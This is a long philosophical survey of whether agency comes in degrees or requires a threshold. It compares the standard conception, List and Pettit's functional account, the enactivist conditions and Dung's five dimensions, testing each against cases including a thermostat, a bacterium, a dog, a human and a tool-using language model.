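# Degrees of agency and the case for eliminating the concept

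## What is agency, and what do the graded and eliminativist views say about it?

An agent is something that acts, rather than something that things merely happen to. Agency is the capacity to act, or the exercise of that capacity. Philosophers since Aristotle have mostly discussed it with adult humans in mind, but biologists, economists and computer scientists now apply the word to bacteria, firms and software. It is unclear whether all of these are agents in the same sense, or to the same extent. On graded views, things can have more or less agency, just as they can be more or less warm. On threshold accounts, a thing must meet some fixed condition to be an agent at all. Other philosophers hold that being an agent depends partly on how an observer describes a thing. Eliminativists hold that nothing is an agent, or that people should give up the concept.

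### Doing and happening

Discussions of agency usually start with the contrast people draw in their own lives between what happens to them and what they do. In *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Agency*, the philosopher Luca Ferrero lists being knocked down by a gust of wind, having a nosebleed and falling asleep as things that happen to a person. Getting up again, playing a sonata and talking with friends are things a person does. A few cases, such as sneezing and compulsive behaviour, do not fit clearly into either group. The contrast still matters in practice. For example, someone who tries to avoid a chasing dog as they would a flying ball will soon find that the dog, unlike the ball, changes course.

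A person can have the capacity to act without using it. Someone who is briefly unconscious is still an agent, and so is someone whose arm jerks in a spasm, although the jerk is not their action.

Turning the contrast into a definition is harder. If agency is the power to make things happen, then the sun is an agent when it causes sunburn and vinegar is an agent when it curdles milk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* notes that agency in this very broad sense is almost everywhere, because anything that enters into causal relations acts on something else. A useful definition must add a condition that separates acting from mere causing.

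### Two definitions

The standard conception of agency goes back to the work of Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson in the 1950s and 1960s. On this conception, a being is an agent if and only if it can act intentionally, which is closely connected with acting for a reason. Agents can also do things unintentionally. Suppose someone turns on a light and alerts a burglar without meaning to. Alerting the burglar is still something they did, because on Anscombe and Davidson's view it is the same event as turning on the light, under another description.

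Many philosophers combine the standard conception with a causal theory, the "standard theory", which holds that an action is intentional when the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. The phrase "in the right way" is meant to exclude cases like one Davidson described. A climber intends to rid himself of another man's weight by loosening his grip on the rope, and the intention so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His intention caused the movement, but the movement was not an action. A philosopher can accept the standard conception, which explains agency through intentional action, and still deny that mental states cause such action.

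On the standard conception, which things are agents depends on what it takes to have beliefs, desires and intentions. Davidson thought that it takes language, which leaves only human beings as agents. Others ascribe such states to an animal whenever that best explains its behaviour. In *Agency*, Pacherie (2026) sees it as a drawback of the whole approach that philosophers who start from human intentional action find it difficult to give a positive account of anything simpler.

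Christian List and Philip Pettit, two philosophers who work on group agency, use a definition that can cover firms and states as well as people. As List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, restates it, an intentional agent is an entity, within some environment, that has

- representational states, which encode how things are;
- motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be;
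- a capacity to interact with its environment on the basis of these states.

List gives the example of a person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea, and goes to the kitchen. The definition is functional, meaning that it identifies the states by what they do, whatever they are made of. List therefore allows for biological agents, electronic agents and "social" agents such as corporations.

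Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, adds a requirement of flexibility. A sunflower reliably turns to follow the sun, but Pettit finds it implausible to count the plant as an agent, since it copes with hardly any variation beyond the angle of the light. A simple robot that sets fallen bottles upright does qualify. It scans a table top, registers the size, shape and position of an overturned bottle, and adjusts its wheels and grip to suit. It can fail in its representations, as when poor lighting misleads it about where a bottle is, or in its action, as when it knocks a bottle off the table. Pettit appeals to intuition to settle how much variation an agent must cope with.

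### Four things that agency is not

The bottle-setting robot shows why it helps to separate agency from consciousness, since List and Pettit's three conditions do not require the robot to feel anything. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* separates the two because consciousness is hard to study, and if agency depended on it, every dispute about who is conscious would become a dispute about who is an agent. Some forms of agency may still require experience, but that would be a discovery, not part of the definition.

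Intelligence is also different from agency. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structures of proteins, solves problems that biologists could not solve for decades. The computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton point out in *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025) that people do not usually call it an agent, because it takes no actions beyond producing predictions.

Whether someone is an agent is a separate question from whether they have free will. A hard determinist such as the eighteenth-century philosopher d'Holbach denies that anything in human psychology matches the ordinary notion of freedom, but can still accept that someone who walks to the kitchen for tea is doing something, while someone who trips on the way is not. Ferrero thinks questions about free will arise only for "full-blooded" agency, the kind that adult humans have.

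Moral agency requires more than agency. On List's account, a moral agent can judge which of its choices are right or wrong and respond to those judgements. A dog that chases a visitor meets the three conditions above, but nobody can sensibly ask it to justify itself. Much confusion between disciplines starts with this distinction. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) reports on a symposium of philosophers and AI researchers. It describes a tension between the two groups' vocabularies, because AI researchers often speak of agents without implying subjectivity or moral responsibility.

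### Five running examples

Five cases will serve throughout as tests of the various views.

A **thermostat** registers the temperature of a room and switches the heating on when it falls below a set point. A **bacterium** keeps itself alive by swimming towards nutrients and away from harmful chemicals. A **dog** chases balls, learns where its food comes from and acquires new preferences over its life. An **adult human** does all this and can also plan years ahead, give reasons and reconsider them. A **language model that runs with tools on a long task** receives a goal from a person, such as repairing a fault in a large body of code, then reads files, runs tests and revises its plan for hours without further instruction. Chai and Railton observe that people mostly set the final goals of current AI agents. The system works out the intermediate steps, unlike a model that returns one piece of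 text in answer to one question.

The table applies the two definitions to the five cases. It uses Davidson's strict version of the standard conception, in which beliefs and desires require language.

| Case | Standard conception (Davidson's version) | List and Pettit's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No, if flexibility is required |
| Bacterium | No | Unclear: do its chemical states represent anything? |
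| Dog | No | Yes |
| Adult human | Yes | Yes |
| Language model with tools | Unclear: it uses language, but does it have beliefs and intentions? | Yes, if its internal states play the two roles |

The views disagree most plainly about the dog. The thermostat is more awkward for List and Pettit than the table suggests, because it nearly meets their three conditions if they are read literally. One part of the device varies with the temperature, another fixes the target, and the device acts on the difference. Only the extra demand for flexibility clearly excludes it. Wider definitions do not simply add cases to the same list. One enactivist account, which ties agency to an organism's maintenance of its own life, counts the bacterium as an agent but not the language model.

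### Three meanings of "agency comes in degrees"

People who say that agency comes in degrees may mean any of three things, and the differences matter for what follows from it.

They may mean that there is **one scale**, so that agency is a single quantity, like temperature, that things have in different amounts. Of any two things, either one has more agency or they have the same amount, so the language model must have a correct place on the line from the thermostat to the human. A series of concepts can look like such a scale without being one. Moss (2024), in *Concepts of Agency*, describes how the philosopher of biology Samir Okasha arranges concepts of agency from a minimal one, which requires only that a thing's activity have an internal source, to a maximal one, which requires that the activity express a prior mental intention. A thing that satisfies the maximal concept has passed a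 stricter test, but it does not follow that it has more of a single quantity.

Another claim is that agency has **several dimensions**. Chai and Railton doubt that a single scale can capture the more developed forms of agency, so they list seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A sponge larva, which can swim towards light and dodge immediate threats but cannot plan, scores low overall. So does a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room and checks the floor for dust. Dung uses five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (the ability to affect the world without someone else's help), planning, and intentionality, by which he means acting for reasons. *Agency from a causal perspective* has eight. On all three accounts, each system has an agency profile, which is its level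 on every dimension. One profile dominates another if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. If neither dominates, there may be no answer to which system has more agency.

The remaining claim is that agency has a **vague boundary**, meaning that in borderline cases it is indeterminate whether a thing is an agent. This claim is independent of the other two. A person standing in a doorway is a borderline case of being in the room, although nobody thinks that being in a room is an important matter of degree. Conversely, age is a matter of degree, but the law can draw an exact line at eighteen.

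Several of these positions can be held together and combined with a threshold. Dung, for example, holds that agency has several dimensions and that borderline cases are likely, but also that a system with no goal-directedness is not an agent, whatever its other abilities. A robot that selects its movements at random would therefore not be an agent. A rival approach defines agency by a single feature. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) identifies this feature as the ability to make counterfactual models, which represent what would happen if one took a given action. This ability may itself come in degrees, so even a one-feature definition leaves room for a graded view.

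### Eliminativism and three milder views

An eliminativist about something denies that it exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Eliminative Materialism* gives demons as an example. People once explained certain kinds of strange behaviour by demonic possession. Modern theories of schizophrenia or Tourette's syndrome include nothing like a malevolent spirit, and the sensible conclusion is that demons never existed. An eliminativist about agency likewise claims that nothing is an agent. On this view, bodies move, and brains and circuits change state, but no dog chases a ball in the sense people mean when they call the chase something the dog does.

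The same word also covers a more practical proposal, which the encyclopedia illustrates with weeds. Weeds exist, but botanists have no use for the category because it depends on what people want in their gardens and cuts across the natural kinds of plant. Some philosophers call the removal of such a category from a science "discourse eliminativism". Ramsey, in *What Eliminative Materialism Isn't*, objects to the label and argues that views of this sort only dissolve a category. The disagreement is partly about words, but it marks a real difference between empty concepts, which apply to nothing, as with demons, and idle concepts, which apply to things but have no use in a particular science, as with weeds in botany. A proposal to eliminate "agent" may rest on either ground, and it may be global, covering all thought and talk, or local to one science or debate.

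**Reductionism** about agency is the view that agents exist but consist in other facts. Similarly, when physicists identified light with electromagnetic radiation, they corrected many earlier beliefs about light without concluding that it doesn't exist. In *Agency*, Wallace states the reductionist view of action in causal terms, saying that the agent's causal role is nothing over and above the causal contribution of the relevant mental events. The standard theory is reductionist in this sense, and it belongs to a framework that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as by far the most widely accepted. Wallace notes that the view conflicts with common sense, because the agent seems to have gone missing from the story. Reductionists deny that anything is missing, since the dog really chases the ball, and its chasing the ball consists in events in the dog causing its movements in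 the right way. Early eliminativists about the mind sometimes held both that sensations do not exist and that they are brain processes, and William Lycan and George Pappas argued in 1972 that they had to choose between these positions.

**Observer-relativity** is the view that whether a thing is an agent depends, at least in part, on how someone describes or predicts it. This need not mean that there are no agents, just as a rock can be a landmark even though it is one only for people who steer by it. The best-known version starts from Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a thing by treating it as having beliefs and goals and acting rationally on them. On an interpretivist reading, an agent is simply anything that can be successfully interpreted this way. List prefers a realist reading, on which successful interpretation is evidence that a thing meets the three conditions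 but does not make it an agent.

**Revision** keeps the concept but changes its content. When astronomers redefined "planet" in 2006, Pluto stopped counting as one, while the other eight were unaffected. *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, by van Lier, proposes that AI researchers reserve "agent" for systems that act autonomously and can have things be "up to" them, which would bring the researchers' usage closer to that of philosophers. Revision can also widen a concept. Dung allows that his five dimensions can be read as conceptual engineering, justified by the usefulness of the result.

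A sufficiently drastic revision of a concept starts to look like elimination. The philosopher David Lewis's account of mental terms provides one test that also applies to agency. The platitudes that people accept about agents together describe a role. Agents exist if something more or less fills that role, even if a few of the platitudes are false, but not if nothing comes close. The test doesn't specify how close is close enough, and in 1960 W. V. O. Quine doubted that explaining mental states as physical states really differed from repudiating them.

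## Does agency come in degrees, or must a thing first pass a threshold?

On graded views, a bacterium, a dog and an adult human differ in how much agency they have, while on threshold accounts they differ in whether they have any.

### Continuity in evolution and childhood

Human beings descend from single-celled organisms through a long series of small changes, and every adult was once a newborn who could not plan or give reasons. Neither history has an obvious moment when an agent appeared. Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, describe a long tradition that sees human agency as a "natural complexification" of simpler kinds, with no essentially different principle added along the way. They do not commit to that strong claim, but they think bacteria are a sensible place to begin.

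Navigation illustrates the kind of series this tradition describes. The bacterium *E. coli* swims towards food, but it registers only the rise and fall of one chemical's concentration and has no access to its own position in space. Honey bees may find their way back to the hive by restoring a remembered sequence of views. Some insects, birds and mammals also use distances, and people think about space and time with symbols. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) describe this series as both "quantitative growth and qualitative transitions", so they think some of the differences are differences of kind.

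Childhood provides intermediate cases. In *Social Agency for Artifacts*, Symons and Abumusab (2024) point out that long before young children can appreciate the consequences, they may grab a toy from someone to play with it. The grab looks intentional, although the child is not yet rational in the way adults are.

These histories show that agency comes in degrees only if a small change can never turn a non-agent into an agent. Claims of this form are often false. If someone steadily heats a pan of water at sea level, its temperature rises gradually, but at about 100 °C a small rise is enough to make the water boil.

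The premise that no small change ever turns a non-agent into an agent also implies that no living person is an agent. The earliest chemical ancestors of life were not agents, so by this premise none of their descendants was either. A defender of degrees can avoid this result by saying that each small change added a little agency. That view is coherent, but it assumes that agency comes in degrees, which is what the argument was meant to show.

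Someone who believes in a threshold for agency should be able to say what is special about it, as physicists can for the boiling point of water. That is the temperature at which the pressure of the water's vapour matches that of the surrounding air, so bubbles can form throughout the liquid. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, puts the threshold for agency at a form of organisation that he thinks the simplest cells already have. Others put it at the first belief, or the first goal that an animal forms for itself.

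### Vague boundaries

A threshold need not be sharp. At some age an infant's reaching may be neither clearly intentional nor clearly a reflex. Someone who thinks that agency requires intentional action can say that, for a while, it is indeterminate whether the infant is an agent. Some philosophers think that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can discover. If they are right, there is a first day on which the infant is an agent. Neither view implies that the infant has a small amount of agency while its status is unclear.

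Some logicians allow degrees of truth, so that "this infant is an agent" might be more true at six months than at two months. But degrees of truth give no way to compare clear cases. "The dog is an agent" and "the adult human is an agent" may both be completely true, yet on a graded view the human has more agency than the dog. Vagueness at the boundary cannot support that comparison, because neither of them is near the boundary.

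One common objection to threshold theories is that nobody can say exactly where the line falls. Vagueness helps threshold theorists answer it. Some men are bald even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, and some things could likewise be agents even though nobody can say exactly where agency begins.

### Capacities that come in degrees

Another argument is that planning, learning and control over one's surroundings all come in degrees, so agency, which consists at least partly of such capacities, plausibly does too. At the 2026 symposium that Facal reports on, the AI researcher Tegan Maharaj proposed goal-directedness, long-term planning, direct impact on the world and flexible behaviour as indicators of agency. Clémence Bergerot works on reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. She found rudimentary agency in such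 systems because they learn by acting on their environment and pursue something, although designers set the reward and the boundary between the system and its environment. She concluded that artificial systems have agency-like capacities to varying degrees.

Something can depend entirely on properties that come in degrees without coming in degrees itself. Whether a candidate passes an exam, for example, depends only on their marks, but they either pass or fail. Dominic Martin, another speaker, argued that the threshold for agency may be lower than people assume, and took this to support a graded view. But a lower threshold would not by itself make agency a matter of degree. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argued at the same event that behaviour can closely resemble an agent's without any beliefs, desires or intentions behind it. If agency requires such states, a system could plan further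 ahead and adapt to more situations without coming any closer to being an agent.

Defenders of degrees can reply that people choose where to put a threshold, as examiners choose a pass mark. If people already know how well a system plans, learns and copes with change, it is unclear what else they would find out by being told that it passes the threshold. Threshold theorists have given several answers.

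### Intentional states

On the standard conception, a thing must also be able to act intentionally to be an agent. The philosopher Kenneth Himma, whom Symons and Abumusab quote, adds that agency seems to presuppose consciousness, which is not a requirement of the standard conception.

Intentional states, such as beliefs and desires, are good candidates for a threshold because they are about something. A stone's temperature is not about anything, so it cannot be false in the way a belief about the weather can. *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence* (Longin, 2020) gives the stricter requirement that the states be about something in their own right. A map represents a city only because people made it and read it that way. Longin thought the AI systems of the time were like the map, since their developers supplied the meaning. In his view, the advantage of the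 standard conception is that it clearly separates action from mere behaviour.

The standard conception may put the threshold for agency in the wrong place. Children and animals seem to act without anything like an adult's beliefs and intentions. Longin adds that adults do most things automatically. This objection is less damaging, because the standard conception requires only that a being *can* act intentionally, and a commuter who drives home without thinking still can. If children acquire beliefs gradually, the threshold will also be as vague as belief is.

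### The three enactivist conditions

Enactivists explain minds through the activity by which living things maintain themselves. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, who work in this tradition, propose three conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for agency.

**Individuality** means the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. An agent cannot depend on an observer to group its parts, because the observer is also an agent and would need another observer, and so on without end.

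**Interactional asymmetry** means that the system as a whole is an active source of its interactions with its environment. The obvious ways to make this precise have problems. If the agent must supply the energy, a gliding bird does not qualify, since the wind carries it and it makes only small adjustments. If changes in the agent must statistically precede changes in the environment, it is hard to distinguish someone who dives off a cliff from someone who falls off it, because their movements differ only for a split second before gravity dominates both.

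Barandiaran and colleagues therefore require only that the agent sometimes alter the conditions under which the interaction takes place. They write *S* for the state of the system and *E* for the state of the environment:

- d*S*/d*t* = *F*<sub>*Q*</sub>(*S*, *E*)
- d*E*/d*t* = *G*<sub>*Q*</sub>(*S*, *E*)
- Δ*p* = *H*<sub>*T*</sub>(*S*), where *p* belongs to *Q*

The equations for *S* and *E* are symmetrical, since how each state changes depends on both. *Q* is the set of conditions that govern the interaction, and *p* is a part of *Q* that the system can change. The asymmetry is in the equation for Δ*p*, where the system's own state changes *p* during some interval *T*. For example, a diver uses her muscles to go from solid ground into free fall, and gravity then pulls her down. The paper concedes that the modeller often chooses what to treat as a condition and what to treat as an ordinary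 variable.

**Normativity** means that the system regulates the interaction by a standard of its own, which it can fail to meet. Someone with Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of their own tremor, but they do not regulate the tremor by such a standard. A living thing can fail to do what it needs to do to stay alive, whereas a planet cannot fail to follow the laws of nature.

The table lists Barandiaran and colleagues' verdicts on four cases and extends their reasoning to the thermostat. Each verdict concerns one interaction, so a kitten that is not an agent when it is being warmed may still be one when it hunts.

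| Case | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Kitten that its mother warms | Yes | No, the mother drives the interaction | Yes | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bacterium that swims towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thermostat | No | Arguably | No | No |

The bacterium produces its own membrane and the chemical network inside it. It changes direction by altering the rotation of its flagella, the threads that propel it, and its survival depends on where it goes. The verdict that it is an agent applies to bacteria whose swimming depends on their metabolism. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open what to say about a useful mechanism that runs independently of the rest of the organism, such as a reflex.

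The thermostat switches the heating on and off, so it arguably has some interactional asymmetry. But screws and wires hold its parts together, and it does not rebuild them. The householder chooses its set point. Barandiaran and Egbert make the same point about coffee machines and cars, which can be broken for one purpose and fine for another. If the room freezes, the thermostat has failed by the householder's standard, but that failure need not damage the device.

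Tomczyk notes in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that the conditions do not mention life, although the model case is a living cell. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that life is sufficient but not necessary for agency, and they suggest that self-sustaining habits or patterns of brain activity might also meet the conditions. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) say in *Transforming Agency* that language models do not meet them.

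The normativity condition is the most disputed. Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo draw on Wittgenstein to argue that attributing norms to agents that are not social is deeply paradoxical, and that dispositions can explain some living processes better. Sugar has a disposition to dissolve in water, but nobody thinks it ought to dissolve. A bacterium might likewise have only a disposition to swim towards food. Enactivists can answer that a bacterium without food stops existing, while a lump of sugar needs nothing to remain a lump. But a candle flame also goes out when its fuel is gone, and it is hard to see that as a failure by the flame. The dispute matters because without norms the conditions could not distinguish a bacterium's swimming from a tremor.

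### Things that are up to the agent

In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) set a threshold that is meant to include humans and higher animals without ruling out artificial systems in advance. It requires that some things be "up to" the system. It is up to a cat whether it scratches the couch or pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. The phrase comes from the philosopher Helen Steward, who thinks that agency is incompatible with determinism. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil sympathize with her view but take no position on whether agents are free.

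They explain the requirement through three factors that always influence what an agent does:

- its accessible history, which is what it has learned and achieved as an individual;
- its adaptive repertoire, which is the set of ways in which it can interact with its environment, and which learning can extend;
- its external environment.

The agent's actions change these factors in turn. An agent must also be able to develop new goals while it pursues its original ones. A capuchin monkey that has learned from other monkeys to crack food open with a stone may start trying to crack open any object it finds. People who know the species can therefore predict the range of things a monkey is likely to do, but not exactly what this monkey will do, because that also depends on its own history.

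A thermostat does not meet this requirement. It has no history that changes how it works, and it never acquires a new goal. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think a bacterium does not meet it either, because a single-celled organism's reaction to something like light depends entirely on the dispositions of its kind. The threshold is not perfectly clear, since a swimming bacterium keeps a chemical trace of the concentrations it met in the last few seconds. They would have to say that such a brief record does not count as learning.

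Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil therefore disagree directly with the enactivists about the bacterium. Enactivists care about the source of its norms, which is its own metabolism, whereas van Lier and Muñoz-Gil care about whether its behaviour reflects its individual history.

### Do thresholds get in the way?

Longin's main argument for a gradual concept of agency is that the existing definitions do not distinguish between artificial systems. No artificial system qualifies as an agent under the narrow definition, which he takes from Davidson. He uses the three enactivist conditions for the broad definition and argues that every AI system meets them: its hardware or software separates it from its environment, it uses computational resources to affect its surroundings, and its designers program it to pursue a goal. A diagnostic program and a humanoid robot therefore fall in the same category under either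 definition.

Longin's reading of the enactivist conditions is much looser than the original. Barandiaran and colleagues say explicitly that a system that only optimises an externally fixed function should not serve as a model of agency. Read strictly, their conditions exclude many of the systems that Longin says they admit. He could still object that two definitions that exclude the same systems also fail to distinguish between those systems. But that need not be a fault in a definition, since "mammal" does not distinguish mice from whales and zoologists use other terms to do so.

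Longin proposes a scale of distinct levels, with the broad notion at the bottom, the narrow notion at the top and other sets of criteria in between. For one middle level he borrows a "minimal theory of mind", which researchers developed to explain how young children and other primates keep track of what others believe without a full grasp of belief. To reach this level, a system must be able to link the movements it observes to goals. It must also encounter objects within a field of awareness, register where they are, and act as if they are still where it last registered them. Longin's gradual account still contains a threshold, because a thing that does not satisfy the broad notion is not on the scale at all.

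Symons and Abumusab object to thresholds more directly. They doubt that the traditional definitions can account for infants, dolphins, bonobos, or people with some cognitive disabilities who plainly act intentionally. They also think that searching for one sharp criterion hinders practical ethics. Suppose a Tesla crashes while its autopilot is on. Investigators need to distinguish the car's decisions from the driver's to divide the blame, and a definition that rules out the car as an agent from the start does not help them.

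Symons and Abumusab add that a car's abilities vary with its situation. It may do well on a motorway and badly in a crowded city centre. It may also control its position precisely but have almost no grasp of social rules. Pedestrians on a narrow street in Lisbon might expect a car to drive partly onto the pavement to let an ambulance pass, but doing so would alarm pedestrians in San Francisco. They conclude that people need to recognise both degrees and kinds of agency.

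Their objection works best against thresholds that require adult human psychology. The minimal account they prefer comes from Barandiaran and colleagues, whose three conditions also set a threshold, though a lower one. The crash example is also less decisive than it looks. Investigators need to know what the software controlled and how reliable it was on that kind of road, and they can find this out without deciding whether the car has any agency.

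In reply, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil agree that the traditional definitions take humans as the model and so exclude most animals. But they want to repair the threshold because they see a "categorical difference" between a system with some agent-like qualities and a system that has agency. They point to how people treat the two. Someone whose cat likes pushing things off tables learns to expect it and stops leaving mugs out. People rely on machines but do not trust them to understand why something is wrong, so they keep fail-safes. If language models were agents like us, we could give them responsibilities that we now give only to one another.

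This shows that people sometimes need a yes-or-no answer, but not that agency has a real threshold. Trust itself comes in degrees. Parents, for example, let a child cross a quiet road before a busy one. The reply would be stronger if something in the system, such as the ability to form new goals, explained why people's expectations change all at once.

### Sebo's three kinds of agency

The philosopher Jeff Sebo avoids a single threshold by distinguishing three forms of agency. In Facal's summary of his talk, minimal agency involves goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment and adaptive autonomy. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions, which let the agent represent the world and pursue the outcomes it prefers. Rational agency adds the ability to reflect on those beliefs and desires and revise them in response to reasons. On a natural reading, a bacterium has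 minimal agency, a dog also has intentional agency, and an adult human has all three.

The forms of agency can be ranked because each includes the simpler ones, but they still differ in kind. Unlike the bacterium, the dog has beliefs and desires, and no improvement in the bacterium's swimming would amount to having them. Longin's scale has almost the same structure, although he calls it gradual.

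Sebo links each form of agency to its own moral questions, and recommends asking which capacities matter for the question at hand instead of whether a system is "really" an agent. This settles some disputes. For example, enactivists and followers of Davidson can both be right about the bacterium if enactivists mean minimal agency and Davidson's followers mean intentional agency.

It doesn't settle all of them, because the continuity argument applies again at each step. According to the minimal theory of mind, young children register where things are without having full beliefs about them. Such children seem to have more than minimal agency, but it is unclear whether they have intentional agency. Sebo could add a fourth form, or say that the boundary is vague. But if researchers kept finding intermediate forms, a series of kinds would become hard to distinguish from a scale.

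### Degrees above a threshold

A property can have a threshold and still come in degrees above it. A person must owe some money to be in debt, but people in debt can owe more or less. Most of the accounts above have this structure, including Dung's. For van Lier, an agent must have some control but can have more or less of it. Barandiaran and colleagues say that normativity must be present but can be stronger or weaker.

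Barandiaran and Egbert show how this could work in a model of a very simple cell with a metabolism and a mechanism for climbing chemical gradients. The cell is viable under some conditions, but under others, which they call precarious, it tends to die unless its environment changes. For the precarious conditions, they define the environmental change that would make the cell viable again. The cell follows its norm when the effect of its behaviour correlates positively with that change. A positive correlation can be weak or strong, so the same measure provides both a threshold and degrees above it.

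Once both sides accept this structure, they can still disagree about what the threshold is. If passing it takes only some control rather than none, a thermostat may pass, since it controls the temperature of a room. But if the threshold is a separate requirement, such as having norms that come from the system itself, even very precise control would not make the thermostat an agent. Where the threshold lies also determines whether the agent-like qualities of things below it are small amounts of agency or no agency at all.

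Threshold theorists and their opponents can also disagree about whether the degrees are degrees of agency itself or of an agent's abilities. Two people can be equally alive although one is much healthier. Similarly, a threshold theorist can say that a dog and an adult human are equally agents, but that the human is better at planning and self-criticism. Someone who thinks the human is more of an agent has to explain why making longer plans adds to agency when greater strength, which also lets a creature do more, perhaps does not.

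## When does one thing have more agency than another?

On Dung's account, planning adds to agency because a creature that plans can pursue its own long-term goals and depends less on its immediate situation. Greater strength alone does not have that effect. Planning is one of the five dimensions of agency he set out in *The Philosophical Quarterly* in 2025. He describes lower and higher levels of each dimension and explains what they imply about which of two things has more agency.

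### Dung's five dimensions

Goal-directedness is the most basic dimension. A system has a low level of it if it seeks out certain states in many different situations and maintains them when something disturbs them. Following Dennett, Dung counts a system as having a goal if attributing the goal to it helps people predict, understand or control what it does. Bacteria pass this test because they reliably avoid harmful chemicals. A pocket calculator fails because it has no state that it keeps returning to, and saying that it wants to get its sums right does not help anyone predict what it will display.

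A high level of goal-directedness requires what psychologists call goal-directed control. The system represents how good various outcomes would be and, separately, which actions lead to them, and combines the two to choose an action. A system under habitual control learns only which actions have had good results in which situations. Psychologists can distinguish the two kinds of control with an outcome devaluation experiment. They teach a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unappealing, for example by making the rat ill after it eats some. If the rat presses less when it next sees the lever, before pressing has had any bad result, it must have been representing the food and not only the value of pressing.

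A system has minimal autonomy if it starts its own behaviour, as a cat does but a television does not. To have a high level of autonomy, it must also learn enough to behave in new ways and acquire goals its designer did not give it. Dung argues that this is necessary because a designer who fixes a system's responses in advance still largely controls it. This reason applies less clearly to animals, since nobody designed a spider's way of building webs.

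A program that only gives advice has no efficacy, because a person must carry out the advice. A system has low efficacy if it acts while a person supervises and corrects it, or if it acts only in a virtual environment. It has high efficacy if it acts successfully on the physical world without assistance or monitoring.

The lowest level of planning is a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, meaning that the system has learned to do things that bring no immediate benefit but make a later one possible. Dung gives scrub jays as an example. Such behaviour does not count if it is entirely hard-wired. Higher levels require coherent plans over longer periods.

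Intentionality, or acting for reasons, involves beliefs. Dung understands beliefs as states that carry information, combine with different desires and change in response to new evidence. Intentionality also involves reflecting on one's reasons and endorsing or rejecting them. Dung thinks beliefs and reflection are together enough for intentional agency, but leaves open whether a simpler creature could have it without them.

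He thinks any combination of high and low levels on the last four dimensions is conceivable, as long as the system has some goal-directedness. All living things have at least a little goal-directedness, autonomy and efficacy, so the minimal levels of these three are more useful for distinguishing among machines than among animals.

### Truth conditions

People who say that one system has more agency than another may have a single dimension in mind. If they mean it literally, Dung counts the claim as true when the first system scores higher on at least one dimension and lower on none. He counts "A is not an agent" as true if and only if A is not even minimally goal-directed, because on his view all the other dimensions presuppose some goal-directedness. A non-agent therefore scores zero on every dimension, so every agent has more agency than every non-agent.

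If each of two agents is ahead on some dimension, neither dominates, but that does not make them equal. If they were equal, any small improvement to one would put it ahead. But suppose a dog is ahead of some system on autonomy and behind it on planning. If the dog got slightly better at planning, it would usually still be behind on that dimension, so neither would dominate.

In *Dimensions of Value*, Hedden and Muñoz defend the same rule for value: one thing is better than another if it is better in one respect and at least as good in all others. They defend it against proposed counterexamples, but there may also be counterexamples to the rule for agency. Suppose that someone with a compulsion becomes better at planning how to satisfy it, and nothing else about them changes. Dung's condition implies that they now have more agency, which is open to doubt.

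Dung claims six virtues for his account. It does not require agents to have evolved or to be made of any particular material. He says it also stays close to established usage, gives agency a role of its own in explanation, and is determinate and informative.

An account is determinate if, for most kinds of beings, there is a fact about whether they are agents, and researchers can find evidence of it. Each of Dung's dimensions suggests evidence to look for, such as whether a system starts its own behaviour, which algorithm it uses to choose, or how it responds in devaluation experiments. An account is informative if it describes the differences between beings in useful detail. A theory on which only humans are agents, and all to the same extent, cannot describe any difference in agency between a bee and a chimpanzee.

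Adding dimensions to a profile makes it more informative, but also makes it less likely that there is a determinate answer to which of two systems has more agency overall.

### Four profiles

The table gives illustrative scores from 0 (none) to 3 (high), and only their order matters. The chess engine learned by playing against itself.

| Case | Goal-directedness | Autonomy | Efficacy | Planning | Intentionality |
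|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Human with locked-in syndrome | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Chess engine | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Some of these scores are debatable. Dung mentions chess engines only as a minimal example of goal-directedness, but an engine seems to meet his description of goal-directed control if it compares the positions its moves would lead to. It scores 0 for autonomy because it does nothing until someone starts a game. The 0 for efficacy in the third row follows Dung, who says that people who can communicate only with their eyes lack efficacy but have high values on every other dimension.

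The dog has more agency than the bacterium, but the other five pairs cannot be ranked. An adult human without the syndrome would score 3 on every dimension and rank above all four.

Dung's condition implies that the human with locked-in syndrome does not have more agency than the bacterium, which is hard to accept. The bacterium scores higher on efficacy because it swims without help. One could reply that 0 is too low a score for the human's efficacy, since someone who writes with an eye tracker affects the world and could use the same equipment to play chess. The human would then match the engine on efficacy and dominate it, but might still score lower on efficacy than the bacterium.

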